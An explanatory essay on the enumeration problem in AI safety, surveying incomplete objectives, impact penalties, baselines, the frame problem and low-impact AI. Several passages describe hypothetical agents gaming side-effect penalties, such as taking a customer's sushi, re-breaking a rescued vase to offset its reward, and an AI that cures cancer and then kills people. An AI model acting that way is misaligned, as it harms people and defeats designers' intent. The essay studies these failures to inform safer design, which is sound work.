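# The enumeration problem: protecting what an objective leaves out without listing it

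## What does holding everything unmentioned fixed mean, and why does it seem to need a list?

The enumeration problem arises when designers try to protect the things an AI agent's objective leaves out. An objective is the quantity an agent works to increase, and in practice it refers to only a small part of what people care about. An agent that pursues it hard enough may damage the rest. The obvious remedy is to also tell the agent to leave everything else as it is. But every action changes something, so "everything else" has to mean the things that matter, and the instruction then seems to need a list of them. Designers who had that list could have written its contents into the objective.

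*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. This is a side effect, meaning a change to the world that the task did not need. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract reward for breaking it. But the robot could do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out sockets or damaging walls, and designers may be unable to identify and penalize them all. An objective that refers to only one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the others, so the agent will accept a major disruption for a tiny advantage on the task.

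### An objective that names only some attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this worry into a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L attributes, which are features that can take different values. In the model, people care about all L attributes, and a utility function U, which rises with every attribute, measures how good a state of the world is for them. A second function C also rises with every attribute, and only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are physically possible, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute i has a lower bound b<sub>i</sub>.

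The designers then give a robot an objective that depends on J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The others are the unmentioned attributes. The robot starts from some initial state and moves the world through possible states, increasing its objective as far as possible. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

Their first theorem is that if the objective rises with each attribute it names, and the world settles into a final state, then every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound.

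The proof starts by supposing that the final state leaves an unmentioned attribute k above its minimum. The robot could then lower k slightly. Because C rises with every attribute, this would free some room under the constraint, which the robot could use to raise a named attribute j. The new state would be possible and would score higher on the robot's objective, which doesn't depend on k, so a robot that optimizes fully would not have stopped at the original state. The proof doesn't assume that the robot is hostile to k. As Rohin Shah observed when the Alignment Newsletter covered the paper, the system takes whatever resources were supporting the omitted attribute and uses them elsewhere.

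The theorem alone is milder than it sounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result is unsurprising and that the final state may not be bad. People can live with the lower bounds if they are comfortable. The second theorem reaches a harsher conclusion by adding the condition that, for any level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, if an unmentioned attribute has a low enough lower bound, optimizing the incomplete objective eventually reduces utility to any given level, whichever attributes the designers chose to include.

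Their worked example is a system that ranks content for the users of an online platform. The designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Their squares may total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Because of the squaring, each further unit of an attribute uses up more of this limit than the one before. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

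To get definite numbers, add two things that the paper does not supply: a lower bound of 0 for each attribute, and a start at (2, 2, 6, 6), where diversity and well-being are high. (The bound of 0 also keeps the example within the theorem's terms, since a sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is not negative.) The starting utility is 16. One route the robot could take looks like this:

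| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Robot's objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6, 6 (start) | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74, 3.74, 6, 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.74, 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 (end) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot's objective rises at every step, but utility climbs to 20, the maximum in this world, and then falls to about 14.1, below where it began. The last step is the worst trade, because the robot destroys the two remaining units of diversity and well-being to gain about 0.14 on its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation follows the same pattern of an early gain, a plateau and a fall, and they found that every possible pair of named attributes ended in a loss.

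Whether the robot does harm depends a good deal on the starting point. If the platform starts out neglected, at (2, 2, 2, 2) with a utility of 8, the same robot raises utility to the same 14.1 and leaves everyone better off. Incomplete objectives do harm when somebody has already looked after the things they leave out.

Now suppose the robot must keep diversity and well-being at 6 throughout. Their squares use up 72 of the 100, and the robot divides the remaining 28 equally between revenue and engagement, so each rises to about 3.74. Utility is then about 19.5, only half a point below the best possible outcome, even though the robot's objective still refers to just two attributes.

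Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general version. Suppose the objective is the true utility function with the unmentioned attributes frozen at their starting values (in the example, revenue plus engagement plus 12). If the robot visits only states in which those attributes keep their starting values, the objective equals the true utility, so any gain in one is an equal gain in the other. The designers can arrive at this objective without naming the frozen attributes. They only have to judge how good the present world would be if only the named attributes changed.

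To keep the unmentioned attributes constant, however, the robot has to know which features of the world they are, what values they have now and which of its actions would change them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this knowledge in their mathematics, but acknowledge that the robot would have to avoid affecting "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". They mention early attempts to avoid this problem by limiting how much the overall state of the world changes, and expect that idea to remain hard to implement robustly.

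### The dilemma

Two claims in their paper sit awkwardly together. If people could express all their preferences to the robot, there would be no misalignment to repair. They cannot, because listing every attribute they care about is intractable. Yet the proposed repair, read literally, calls for the missing part of that same list. Set out as a dilemma, the enumeration problem is this:

- If the designers cannot name the unmentioned attributes, they cannot tell the agent what to hold fixed, and the constraint never gets written.
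- If the designers can name them, they can put them into the objective, and the constraint has nothing left to do.

Most of the literature accepts the first horn. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits a reward function into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should behave in its environment whatever the task is. Designers build an agent with a task in mind, so they can anticipate most of what belongs in the first part. The second part has to cover everything else that could go wrong, so designers misspecify it more often. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), like earlier work by Amodei and colleagues, connects this difficulty with the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing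 each thing.

A list has problems besides its length. A page on *low impact* agents on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, argues that choosing which variables an agent must not disturb is itself a question about values, as complex and fragile as human values are. Missing one entry can lead to catastrophe. A list can also go out of date, because an agent that gains new abilities can affect things that nobody listed because they used to be out of its reach. *Worrying about the Vase*, a blog post, describes a method called whitelisting, which permits a few kinds of effect and penalizes all the others. This is safer against unforeseen effects and probably needs a shorter list, but somebody still has to write it.

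*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures the burden in bits. In its model, a designer sends the agent a message about what the designer wants, and the agent builds its reward function from that message alone. The message must contain at least as many bits as the agent's reward function carries about the designer's true one. The paper gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent ends in catastrophe unless that number of bits is prohibitively large. This strongly supports the first horn, but the result covers only fixed objectives that score outcomes alone, and agents far more capable than a household robot. It also counts only what the designer sends. In the model, the reward function contains no information about the agent's surroundings beyond what the designer's preferences imply. A penalty that the agent works out for itself,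 by comparing the world with how it would have gone without the agent, therefore seems to fall outside the result.

The second horn has had less scrutiny, and its step from naming an attribute to knowing its worth is too quick. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that an objective which rises with every attribute people value can still lead to very bad outcomes if it trades those attributes off at the wrong rates.

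An attribute-agnostic measure, which gauges how much an agent changes the world without needing a list of attributes to protect, would avoid the first horn. The page on low impact describes the hope that "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core, even though "have no bad side effects" plainly does not. Krakovna and colleagues likewise aim to discourage side effects without explicitly penalizing each disruption or defining disruptions by features fixed in advance.

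### A robot, a room and a penalty

The main attempts come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which behaviour brings the most reward. *Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, describes a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, though it may have to run over an occasional ant. To introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, we can use a similar robot that has to deliver a parcel to the far side of a room. At the start, the room contains an intact vase, a shut door and a lamp that is off. The robot can open and shut the door and switch the lamp on and off any number of times. It can also break the vase but cannot mend it. It can deliver the parcel without changing any of the three.

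A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. This room has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, leaving aside the positions of the robot and the parcel. At each time step the robot takes an *action*, such as moving forward or pressing the lamp switch. The action and whatever else is happening in the room determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A *reward* is a number the robot receives at each step, say 1 when it delivers the parcel and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process.

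*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives n steps from now is multiplied by 0.9<sup>n</sup>. Suppose the straight path to the far side takes two steps and goes through the vase, while the detour around it takes three. The straight path is then worth 0.9² = 0.81 and the detour 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The *optimal value* of a state is the largest expected total of discounted reward that any policy can obtain from it. Here it is 0.81, and the policy that obtains it breaks the vase, because arriving one step sooner gains the robot 0.08 and its reward does not depend on the vase.

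The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

An *impact penalty* is an amount subtracted from the agent's reward in proportion to how far it changes the world. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

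Here r is the task reward for taking action a<sub>t</sub> in state s<sub>t</sub>, and s<sub>t+1</sub> is the state that follows. The *baseline* s′<sub>t+1</sub> is the state against which we measure change. The *deviation measure* d turns the difference between s<sub>t+1</sub> and the baseline into a number, and the weight β sets how much that number counts against the task reward. In the room, the robot takes the long way round if the discounted total of the penalty for the broken vase is more than 0.08.

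Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette to explain the choice of a penalty over a flat prohibition. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but you can't make an omelette without it. A rule against all irreversible change would forbid the omelette however large its reward. A moderate penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large gain from making the omelette. But somebody has to choose β, and the robot will break the vase if it is too small and do nothing at all if it is too large.

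### Fixed compared with what?

"Leave everything else as it is" can mean at least three things, depending on the baseline the outcome is compared with, and two of them give the agent perverse incentives.

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise, the agent is also penalized for changes that would have happened without it. Stopping such a change to lower the penalty is called *interference*. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. Eating is irreversible and takes the world away from its starting state, so an agent whose only task is to cross the restaurant has an incentive to take the dish off the belt on its way. In their simulations, agents did this under two of the three deviation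 measures that they combined with the starting-state baseline. In the parcel room, the equivalent would be a robot that stops someone from switching on the lamp.

The *inaction* baseline replaces the starting state with the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing all along. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to stop the meal. But a new problem arises when the agent's task is to change an outcome. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on the belt and rewarded the agent for taking it off before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so the agent is penalized for as long as the rescued vase stays whole. Under many of the penalties they tested, the agent lifted the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on to break. This is called *offsetting*, which means undoing a wanted result after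 being rewarded for it, in order to lower the penalty.

Offsetting does more harm when the stakes are higher. The page on low impact describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to return the death rate to what it would have been without the cure. In the parcel room, where the stakes are lower, a robot with the inaction baseline has a reason to switch the lamp off again if the recipient switches it on to see what has arrived.

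*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to remove this incentive. At each step, it compares the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on that step, given everything it had already done. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only when it does so, and it gains nothing by putting the vase back on the belt, which would count as a new change. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline performed well in both the sushi world and the vase world.

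Comparing the state right after an action with the state right after a no-op misses delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The fix is to run both states forward with the agent idle and compare the outcomes. The vase breaks in one and stays whole in the other, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

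Even so, the no-op can be a poor standard of harmlessness. Amodei and colleagues noted that suddenly stopping is anything but passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about a car on a highway, where doing nothing likely means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out an odd consequence, which is that if the baseline at every moment is a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

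The stepwise baseline also removes some incentives that designers would want to keep. In a case that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent opens the front door on its way to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase inside if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and it gains nothing by shutting the door afterwards. Designers want the agent to shut the door, because opening it was only a means to the task, but they don't want it to put the rescued vase back on the belt, because that would undo the purpose of the task. None of the three baselines distinguishes these cases, and Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new one.

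Each baseline also assumes something about how the world comes to be well arranged. As Turner and colleagues explain, the starting-state baseline assumes that someone has already arranged it well. The inaction baseline assumes that other processes would do so if the agent did nothing, and the stepwise version assumes that those processes will continue to respond to what the agent does. None of these assumptions names an attribute, so a designer can choose a baseline without a list, but the choice still requires judgement.

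The deviation measure, which turns the difference between two rooms into a number, can reintroduce the list. If it is based on the vase, the door and the lamp, it relies on a list made by whoever described the room. An attribute-agnostic measure must be based on something else. The three main candidates are the similarity of the whole state to the baseline, the range of states the agent can still reach, and how well the agent could still pursue randomly drawn goals.

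## If designers could name the attributes, would they still need the constraint?

The enumeration problem looks like a proof that a constraint on side effects is either impossible or useless. It rests on four premises:

1. Designers who can name an attribute can put it into the objective, and that is enough to protect it.
2. A constraint protects only the attributes that it names.
3. The names have to come from the designers.
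4. The designers have to supply the names before the agent acts.

If all four premises are true, the objective could already have protected every attribute that a constraint can protect, so the constraint is pointless. But if naming an attribute is not enough to protect it through the objective, a constraint is useful even to designers with a complete list. If any of the other premises is false, a constraint might protect attributes that no designer named.

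### Naming an attribute is easier than weighing it

A designer only has to name an attribute to freeze it, but to put it into an objective, the designer also has to say how much of it is worth giving up for a little more of everything else. People can often name the attribute without knowing that tradeoff. The owner of the parcel room knows she wants the vase left whole, but may have no idea how many minutes of the robot's time the vase is worth.

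Listing every attribute with the wrong weights can do worse than listing only half of them and freezing the rest. In the online platform example, suppose the designers name all four attributes in the objective but count revenue and engagement at ten times their true worth relative to diversity and well-being. The system ends at about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), where utility is about 15.5, less than the 16 it started with. Designers who left diversity and well-being out of the objective and froze them at 6 got 19.5.

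Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result that makes good use of this difference. In one version of their model, the designers replace the objective at regular intervals, and each new objective refers to only two attributes. One is the attribute where the resources needed for a small increase would currently buy the most utility, and the other is the one where they would buy the least. The robot holds the rest constant. Under the model's assumptions, the world then converges to the best possible state. These designers know every attribute and the freeze still helps them, because they only ever have to weigh two attributes against each other. (They do have to know which two, which is already a good deal to know.)

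Freezing an attribute still gives it a kind of weight, since it treats the attribute as worth more than any gain on the task. Weld and Etzioni (1994) chose this approach deliberately in *The First Law of Robotics*. They wanted an agent that follows orders without doing harm, and they considered giving it a utility function over states of the world. One objection was that such an agent may have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. They instead used strict priorities, with some conditions overriding the user's orders and others giving way to them, so the user only has to sort conditions into two groups. However, the agent can't make trade-offs. If it can free up disk space only by deleting valuable files, it refuses, however badly the user needs the space. Weld and Etzioni left open whether an agent could handle trade-offs without the heavy computation they were trying to avoid.

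An impact penalty is a compromise. It allows trade-offs, but the designer sets a single weight, β, for everything the objective leaves out instead of one for each attribute. So naming the attributes is not enough. Designers would also have to weigh them, and using a constraint avoids only some of that weighing.

### A rule can cover things that nobody has listed

A sign that reads "Do not touch anything in this room" covers every object in the room, including ones the sign's writer never saw. Logicians call this quantification, and we commonly express it with words like "every" and "nothing". AI researchers needed a formal version of it to deal with the frame problem.

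John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised this puzzle about what actions leave unchanged in 1969, while working on how to describe actions in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object puts it in the new place. If you paint a red object blue and then move it from the house to the garden, you would expect it to still be blue. But from these rules alone, you can conclude only that it is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

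The crude remedy is to add one statement that moving an object does not change its colour, another that painting it does not change its position, and so on. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra statements. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000, most of them too obvious for anyone to want to write.

The better remedy is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Researchers call this default the common sense law of inertia. It was hard to formalize because nobody can list all its exceptions in advance, and in classical logic adding a fact never cancels a conclusion. For example, moving an object usually leaves its colour unchanged, but not if you move it into a pot of paint. Researchers developed logics that allow such exceptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical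 problem as more or less solved. Many planning programs achieve the same effect with a simple convention. The description of each action lists what the action changes, and the program leaves everything else as it was.

This convention helps a robot predict that the vase will stay whole while it switches on the lamp, but it gives the robot no reason to keep the vase whole. The designers need an instruction for that, and Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* conditions were an early attempt to write one.

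Weld and Etzioni's main example is a software agent that a user asks to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. To prevent this, the user adds a dont-disturb condition that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. If this was true of a file at the start, it must remain true after each of the agent's actions. An agent that is about to delete an uncopied file must therefore copy it to tape first or find another plan, but it need not recover a file that was already lost. Because an agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb condition, the conditions can never contradict each other. Weld and Etzioni added a weaker instruction, *restore*, for things like open drawers and uncompressed files. The agent may disturb these while it works but should put them back by the end, unless that conflicts with its orders.

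In Weld and Etzioni's approach, one dont-disturb condition protects every file on the disk, including files the user has forgotten, but the user still has to think of files and backups. In another of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, which no condition about files would prevent. Because the instructions quantify over objects, the user doesn't have to list every object, but does still have to list each kind of condition.

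Designers can also quantify over the conditions by telling the agent to change as few variables in its model as possible. This instruction doesn't name any of the variables, so the premise that a constraint protects only what it names is false. How well the instruction works depends on which variables the model contains.

### The agent may know what the designers never considered

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, look at where those variables come from. Planning researchers have often built the model of the world and the goal together by hand, so the person who set the goal knew every variable and could say which ones the plan should change and which it should leave alone. If a program learns its model from data, the person who sets the goal may never have seen the variables. Klassen and colleagues list several ways this leads to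 incomplete goals. People may not know that a variable exists, may misunderstand what it refers to (such as how little an object has to be before the model counts it as "small"), or may expect the program to fill in the gaps with common sense, as another person would.

The same ignorance can also help avoid the enumeration problem. If the learned model has a variable for whether the vase is intact, the program can predict that a plan will break the vase, even though nobody mentioned vases. Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot truck that has to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil as it drives, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal refers only to the factory, but the model has a variable for oil in each cell of the map. A planner that minimizes the number of changed variables therefore favors plans that leave less oil behind, such as one in which the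 truck cleans a few cells.

The truck example is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers built the truck's world by hand and included the oil variables themselves. It shows what a planner can do with a suitable model, but not whether learned models will be suitable. Klassen and colleagues say that a program that learns its variables from something like images needs a vocabulary rich enough to describe possible side effects as well as the goals people are likely to state. They also note that counting changed variables does not distinguish bad side effects from harmless ones. Still, designers do not have to supply the attributes' names whenever the agent's model is richer than their list, which seems likely for a model that already covers most of what people talk about.

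### Contracts for events that nobody can describe

Economists have a similar puzzle about contracts, most of which leave out many events that could matter. They often explain these gaps by the cost of foreseeing and describing everything that might happen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out the link between incomplete contracts and incomplete objectives. If the economists' explanation is right, people can't plan for what they can't describe beforehand, which is close to the premise that designers must name the attributes before the agent acts.

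Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that the parties to a contract may not need to foresee every relevant event. They care about events because of the payoffs, meaning how well off each party ends up. If they can forecast the possible payoffs and their probabilities, they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know what has happened. Dekel et al. (1998) give an everyday example. Roadworks, ambulances and petrol stops may all affect your route to work, but if you have a good estimate of how long each route takes, it doesn't matter which of these you thought of.

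In a simple example from Maskin and Tirole, a buyer will need a good that will be worth 100 to her, but neither she nor the seller can describe it yet. Any other good will be worth nothing to her. They agree that the seller will offer a good later, and that the buyer will either accept it and pay 100 or reject it and pay nothing. The seller therefore gets paid only by offering the right good. In harder cases, one party reports which actions are possible and what each is worth to both sides, the other may challenge the report, and large fines make lying unprofitable.

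The result depends on some strong assumptions:

- Both parties learn what has happened, and a court can check whether a proposed action is possible.
- They can describe some fallback at the outset, such as not trading.
- They can commit themselves not to renegotiate. (In the models that economists usually study, it is enough if they are slightly averse to risk.)
- The contract doesn't need to distinguish between events that differ only in ways that leave payoffs unaffected.

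Maskin and Tirole give an example where the last assumption fails. A worker's widget comes out blue if she works hard and red if she shirks. Nobody cares about the colour, but it is perfect evidence of effort. If the parties can't foresee the colours, they have to base her pay on quality instead, which depends partly on luck. Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, adds that even when the theorem holds, the parties may do worse than they would with a contract that covers every event. The theorem shows only that being unable to describe events does not add to that loss.

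A scheme that assumes both parties know what has happened can fail if they are even slightly unsure. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, consider a good that is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer, who must report which. When both sides know the answer, a scheme of challenges and fines makes the buyer report it honestly. But suppose each side has only a slightly unreliable signal of the good's worth, and the buyer's is much more accurate. If the buyer's signal indicates 14 but he reports 10, a seller who expects honest reports will conclude that her own signal was wrong, and won't risk a challenge. Buyers therefore have a reason to lie, however small the chance of error.

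The AI counterpart of such a contract would be an agent that describes a plan's effects before carrying it out, so that its designers can judge them. The designers would need no list in advance, only the ability to recognize a bad effect from an honest description. But Maskin and Tirole's result requires both sides to know the same things, which fits badly with the hope that the agent will know more than its designers and notice what they missed. Designers therefore don't need to name effects in advance if they can check those effects for themselves, but they may well need to name the rest.

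### What counts as a change?

The dilemma has been unconvincing so far. It is more convincing in suggesting that a rule against changing anything else still needs a standard for what counts as a change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, points out that every event has some effect on every later event it can reach. If you twitch your thumb, the moving atoms slightly change the gravity around them, which in time exerts minute forces on atoms at the other side of the galaxy. An agent forbidden to change anything beyond its task therefore cannot act. If the agent instead loses reward for each variable it affects, the penalty doesn't influence its choice, because every action affects every variable and so incurs the same penalty. Yudkowsky adds that tests may not reveal the problem. A weak agent with a crude model of the world will conclude that most of its actions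 leave most things unchanged, so it will look careful, but it may stop being careful once it has a better model.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related difficulty about the common sense law of inertia, the claim that most things stay the same when somebody acts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When Fodor switches off his fridge, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. So the law is true only if we describe the world in suitable terms, and it is hard to say what makes terms suitable. According to Lormand's *Frame Problem*, AI researchers including Drew McDermott and Pat Hayes protested that such puzzles have no connection with the original frame problem. They have a point about prediction, since a program can represent the effect on fridgeons in a single line.

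A penalty is more vulnerable to this difficulty because it adds up the changes. Suppose the description of the parcel room includes the brightness of 500 patches of wall. Switching on the lamp then changes 501 variables, while breaking the vase changes one. A robot that minimizes the count would break the vase rather than switch on the lamp. Somebody has to decide that the patches of wall matter less, and Yudkowsky argues that such decisions depend on what people care about.

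He makes the same argument about consequences. If you ask an AI to paint all cars pink, you expect people to notice that their cars are pink, and you don't want the AI to prevent that. You also don't want it to use pink paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves. Both the noticing and the copying are further consequences of painting the cars. The obvious difference is that people accept the first and not the second. But an agent would have to know about human values to use that difference, and the simple rule was meant to work without such knowledge.

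This is a good argument that some judgement about values has to enter somewhere, but that judgement needn't be as long as the original list. A designer who decides to ignore patches of wall makes one choice about how to describe the room, and that choice may protect many things the designer never thought of.

### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a more sweeping claim for the dilemma's side, which is that a complete specification of harm is mathematically impossible. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. H(O) is the entropy of harm, which is the average number of bits needed to settle whether a situation is harmful. I(O; I) is the mutual information between harm and the specification, which is how many of those bits the specification supplies. Young's theorem is that whenever something outside the system determines what is harmful,

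$$I(O; I) < H(O)$$

so that some uncertainty about harm always remains.

The first step of the proof assumes the gap that the theorem is supposed to establish. It says that harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. The second step says that a perfect specification would determine harm completely, which contradicts the first. But being external isn't enough to create a gap. Suppose the owner of the parcel room cares only about the vase, and the vase is broken in half of the situations that might arise. Whether a situation is harmful is then worth one bit, which is H(O). Her preference is external to the robot, but the specification "a broken vase is harmful" supplies the whole bit, so I(O; I) equals H(O). Information theory guarantees only that I(O; I) is never more than H(O), which is compatible with a perfect specification.

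Young's other main claims, such as that no agent can fully learn an ambiguous concept from finite experience, are conjectures with supporting arguments. The paper is strongest on disagreement. In medical triage, people differ over whether a doctor does less harm by treating five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write a complete definition of harm, and the bound on message length that Marklund and colleagues properly proved supports the same doubt. But even if Young's theorem were sound, it would count against attempts to define harm, not against an attribute-agnostic measure, which is meant to limit change without settling which changes are harmful.

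The dilemma therefore fails, most plainly because a constraint can cover attributes it doesn't name. It would fail even if designers had a full list, because they would still find it easier to freeze an attribute than to decide how much weight to give it. A narrower problem remains. A rule that covers every attribute also covers the patches of wall and the fridgeons, so the designers need a deviation measure that treats these as less important than the vase without anyone having named the vase.

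## Can the agent simply be told to keep the whole state of the world similar?

The most direct way to protect a vase that the objective doesn't mention is to penalize any difference between the actual world and the world as it would have been without the agent. The designers choose a distance, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of states, and use it as the deviation measure without listing any attributes.

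The simplest distance counts the variables that differ. In the parcel room, breaking the vase and opening the door each change one variable, so each adds 1 to the distance. Suppose something blocks the detour, and the robot must either break the vase or open the door and leave it open. If the way through the door takes even one step longer, the robot breaks the vase however large the weight β is, because β multiplies the same number in both cases.

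For continuous variables, such as the angle of the door, designers can add up the sizes of the differences. But then someone has to decide how large a change in the door's angle counts as much as a change to the vase.

The page on *low impact* considers a distance that seems to avoid this choice by adding up how far each atom ends up from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. If we weight atoms by mass, a rough calculation for the parcel room gives a score of 1 for a 1-kilogram vase whose pieces scatter by a metre on average. A 20-kilogram door, 80 centimetres wide, that swings through a right angle scores about 11. This distance therefore gives the robot a reason to prefer breaking the vase to swinging the door.

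The same distance does worse on a larger scale. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an example by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would add very little to the distance compared with all that displaced mass. Scattering the atoms of eight billion people, at 60 kilograms each, over a thousand kilometres would score the same as moving the whole Earth by 0.08 micrometres, about a thousandth of the width of a hair.

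### Doors shut again and vases don't mend

In an article for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna objects that distance from the default outcome ignores which states the agent can still reach, and so treats reversible and irreversible effects alike. The count has this flaw because it treats an open door like a broken vase, even though only the door can be put back as it was.

A distance can take some account of this if the agent gets a refund for undoing a change. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, designed such a penalty. If d<sub>t</sub> is the distance from the baseline at step t and γ is the discount factor, the agent pays γd<sub>t+1</sub> − d<sub>t</sub> at that step. When we discount these payments and add them up over T steps, all the terms in the middle cancel:

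$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,(\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0$$

The distance is zero at the start, so the total penalty depends only on the final state. With γ = 0.9, a robot that opens the door, drives through and shuts it behind itself receives a penalty of 0.9, then reductions of 0.09 and 0.81, for a total of zero. A robot that breaks the vase or opens the door in its first step, and finishes two steps later without undoing the change, receives a total penalty of 0.73. The reductions therefore help only with changes that the robot itself reverses before it finishes. In a range of grid worlds (small simulated spaces made of squares), this penalty prevented side effects and still let agents finish their tasks. In the more complex worlds of *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a simple side-effect penalty almost always lowered performance.

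### A wire through an unstable gas

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked out the most ambitious version of the idea. They had in mind an AI that might become far more capable than its designers, and they gave it the goal

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here u scores the task, R measures the impact and μ is the weight, as β was earlier. The task score u is given an upper bound that is easy to get close to, so the AI can't make up for an enormous impact with an enormous gain on the task.

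R compares the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch on the AI, a version of the inaction baseline. To make that comparison definite, Armstrong and Levinstein send the switching-on signal along a wire that passes through something unpredictable, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The AI can then estimate how likely various futures are given X and given ¬X. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people outside can't see whether it is running, because its mere existence would otherwise change how they behave.

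Comparing the probability of each possible world w given X with its probability given ¬X does not measure the AI's impact, because a complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running in it. Any world that is possible under X is therefore impossible under ¬X, and an idle AI looks as different from the baseline as one that conquers the planet. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is infinite for the same reason.

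So Armstrong and Levinstein first sort the worlds into coarse groups. They choose a set of variables, write V<sub>w</sub> for the values of those variables in world w, and treat two worlds with the same values as the same world. Their examples of variables are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. To constrain a superintelligent AI, they think designers would need millions or billions of these. The penalty is then

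$$R = \max_w \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|$$

Nobody has to measure the variables, since the AI only needs to estimate R. The definitions can be imprecise too. "The closing numbers in Shanghai" could just mean the signal on a particular wire, even though the wire would carry noise in worlds with no stock exchange. But designers must leave out anything tied too closely to X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. They could include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

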